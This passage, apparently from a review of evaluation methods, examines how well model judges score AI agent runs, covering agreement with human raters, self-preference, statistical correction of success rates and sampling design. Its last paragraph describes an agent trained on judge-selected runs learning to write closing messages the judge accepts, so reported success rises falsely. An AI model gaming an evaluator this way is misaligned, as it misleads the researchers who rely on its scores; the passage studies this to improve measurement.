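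Agreement also depends on who the human raters are. In iOSWorld, four annotators each labelled a different set of runs, and the judge's kappa with them ranged from 0.64 to 0.92. Each set had only 26 to 47 runs, so some of this variation is chance, and some may reflect differences in how hard the runs were. Still, a study that used only one of these annotators could have reported a kappa of 0.64 or 0.92. Taking the majority of three labels, as Ma and colleagues did, makes the result less dependent on one person.

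The kappas of 0.19 to 0.32 in the audit by Dong and colleagues come from the same contested runs on which the two groups of people reached only 0.59. When two judges give opposite verdicts, at least one must disagree with the human, so selecting such runs lowers agreement. The results show that a judge is a poor substitute for a person on contested runs, but they don't measure agreement on ordinary runs.

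### Whether judges favour their own family

A judge might favour agents built on the same model, or on models from the same company. Language models have shown this bias when rating text. Xue and colleagues expect it to matter less for agents, because the judge mostly examines screenshots of websites rather than text written by a model. That is plausible for WebJudge, which ignores the agent's final message, but less so for judges that read the agent's reasoning at every step.

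Wang and colleagues considered the danger small because GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as judge, ranked itself below four Claude models. This is weak evidence, since a neutral judge might have scored it even lower. The same judge ranked the three GPT-5.6 models highest on the share of feasible subgoals completed. That ranking may be correct, but confirming it would require human labels or a judge from another company.

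Jang and colleagues ran a better test of whether a judge favours its own model family. Their usual judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, had already scored runs by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and they had Gemini 3 Flash rescore them. On average, Gemini passed three percentage points more of these runs than the GPT judge did, but four points fewer of the runs by Claude Opus 4.6, so it wasn't simply more lenient. If anything, the GPT judge was relatively strict with its own family. It also passed fewer of the GPT-5.4 Mini runs than people did (34.4% against 40.6%), although people labelled only 32 of them.

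Ma and colleagues rescored every run with Gemini 3.0 Flash and Qwen 3.5. The rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99, and they found no sign that their Claude judge had favoured Claude agents. Ning and colleagues report consistent results with a Gemini judge in place of Claude Sonnet 5. These checks make strong favouritism unlikely on these benchmarks, but they can't rule out a weakness that all the judges share, such as giving higher scores to agents that end with a confident message.

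### Correcting a judge's success rate

Researchers can get a good estimate of an agent's success rate from an imperfect model judge if they know how often it passes failed runs and how often it fails successful ones. They can estimate both rates by having people label a sample of the runs.

Two quantities describe the judge. Sensitivity is the share of truly successful runs that it passes, which is the same as recall. Specificity is the share of truly failed runs that it fails. Write $Se$ and $Sp$ for the two, $\theta$ for the agent's true success rate and $p$ for the rate the judge reports. The judge passes a share $Se$ of the successes and, by mistake, a share $1 - Sp$ of the failures:

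$$p = \theta \, Se + (1-\theta)(1-Sp)$$

Collecting the terms that contain $\theta$ gives:

$$p = \theta\,(Se + Sp - 1) + (1 - Sp)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 reports a success rate of 60%. The true rate is then $(0.60 + 0.80 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.80 - 1) = 0.40/0.70 \approx 57\%$. In 1,000 runs, that means about 571 successes and 429 failures. The judge passed 514 of those successes and 86 of the failures, or 600 runs in all.

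Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test. The formula works badly when the judge is weak. If a judge passes runs at random, its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, so the denominator is zero and the judge's verdicts contain no information about the true rate.

The results from MM-ToolSandBox show how much a correction can matter. The judge passed 32 of the 44 runs that the experts passed, a sensitivity of 0.73, and failed 54 of the other 56, a specificity of 0.96. It reported a success rate of 48.8% for the best agent, Claude 4.5 Opus. The corrected rate is:

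$$\frac{0.488 + 0.964 - 1}{0.727 + 0.964 - 1} \approx 65\%$$

Ma and colleagues describe their published rates as lower bounds, and this calculation suggests that the true rate may be much higher. But the correction is uncertain. The sample contained only 44 successes, so the sensitivity could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.58 to 0.84, which alone puts the corrected rate between about 56% and 83%. The sample also mixed runs from five agent configurations, and the judge may be more or less strict with this one.

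### Prediction-powered inference

A second method, prediction-powered inference, skips sensitivity and specificity. It starts with the judge's success rate on a large set of runs and adds the average difference between human and model verdicts on a smaller, labelled set. If the judge gives verdicts $f_i$ on $N$ unlabelled runs, and people give verdicts $Y_j$ on $n$ labelled runs where the judge's verdicts are $f_j$, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the estimate is:

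$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (Y_j - f_j)$$

Suppose the judge passes 60% of 1,000 runs. On another 100 runs from the same source, the judge passes 58% and human raters pass 50%. The judge's pass rate is eight points too high on those 100 runs, so the estimated human pass rate for the 1,000 runs is $60\% - 8\% = 52\%$.

The labelled runs alone would have given 50%. The benefit of adding the judge is a smaller margin of error, which depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. Suppose that, on the 100 labelled runs, the judge wrongly passed 11 and wrongly failed 3. The differences $Y_j - f_j$ then have a variance of $0.14 - 0.08^2 \approx 0.134$, and the standard error is:

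$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{1000} + \frac{0.134}{100}} \approx 0.040$$

The 95% interval is therefore about 52% plus or minus 8 points. With only the 100 human labels, it would be 50% plus or minus 10 points. In this case, adding the judge's 1,000 verdicts narrows the interval about as much as roughly 60 more human labels would, so most of the precision still comes from the human labels.

A poor judge can make the estimate less precise. If the judge had disagreed with people on 30 of the 100 runs, with the same net error of eight, the margin of error would have been 11 points, wider than without the judge. Researchers can avoid this by giving the judge's verdicts less weight when it often disagrees with people.

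The earlier formula gives almost the same answer. In this example, the judge's sensitivity is $47/50 = 0.94$ and its specificity is $39/50 = 0.78$, so the corrected rate is 53%.

### Choosing which runs to label

Both calculations assume that people label a random sample. Reviewing only the runs the judge marked as failures would inflate the agent's score, because runs the judge wrongly passed would still count as successes. If people choose the runs that look most interesting, they will probably overestimate how often the judge errs.

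Researchers can still label more of some runs than others if they adjust for it. Suppose the judge passed 600 of 1,000 runs and failed 400. People check 50 runs at random from each group, and find that 10 of the passes and 5 of the failures are wrong. The estimate weights each group by its size:

$$0.60 \times \frac{40}{50} + 0.40 \times \frac{5}{50} = 0.52$$

This design guarantees enough examples of both kinds of verdict, which helps when an agent rarely succeeds.

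Repeated runs of a task tend to pose the same difficulty for the judge. A judge that misreads "refundable" in one run of the Lisbon task will probably misread it in the next. Researchers therefore learn less about the judge from labelling ten runs each of ten tasks than from labelling one run each of a hundred tasks, and the usual formulas will understate the margin of error when runs are repeated.

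The raters should also not see the judge's verdict or explanation, since either could make them more likely to agree with the judge. A correction can only bring the estimate closer to the rate these raters would give if they judged every run. If they would overlook the newsletter, the corrected rate won't account for it either.

### When the agent changes

A correction for a model judge's errors may work for one agent but not for another. On Online-Mind2Web, WebJudge with o4-mini put SeeAct's success rate at 30.0%, close to the human figure of 30.7%. For Claude Computer Use 3.7, it gave 47.3%, nine points below the human figure. Someone who had checked the judge only on SeeAct would have seen no need for a correction and would have underrated Claude.

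The iOSWorld data allow a small test of the same problem. On the Claude Opus 4.6 runs, the judge's sensitivity was 0.85 and its specificity 0.92. Using those values to correct the judge's success rates gives 43% for 32 runs by Gemini 3 Flash, of which people passed 47%, and 35% for 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini, of which people passed 41%. Each gap is only one or two runs, so it could be chance. But the judge also agreed with people less often on these two agents' runs (75% and 81%) than on Opus's (89%). Jang and colleagues attribute some of this drop to the smaller samples and to having a single annotator for each run.

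Researchers who compare several agents should therefore label some runs from each one, and label a new sample whenever they change the agent, the tasks or the judge. Changes to the judge are easy to miss because a company may update a model without changing its name. Requesting a dated version, as Xue and colleagues did with GPT-4o, keeps the model the same for as long as the company offers that version.

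Recalibration matters most after developers have used the judge to train the agent. If the judge's precision is 70%, three in ten of the runs it selects as good examples are failures, and the agent learns from those too. The agent may learn to write closing messages that the judge tends to accept. The judge's false positive rate would then rise along with the agent's reported success rate, and only new human labels would reveal the extra false positives.
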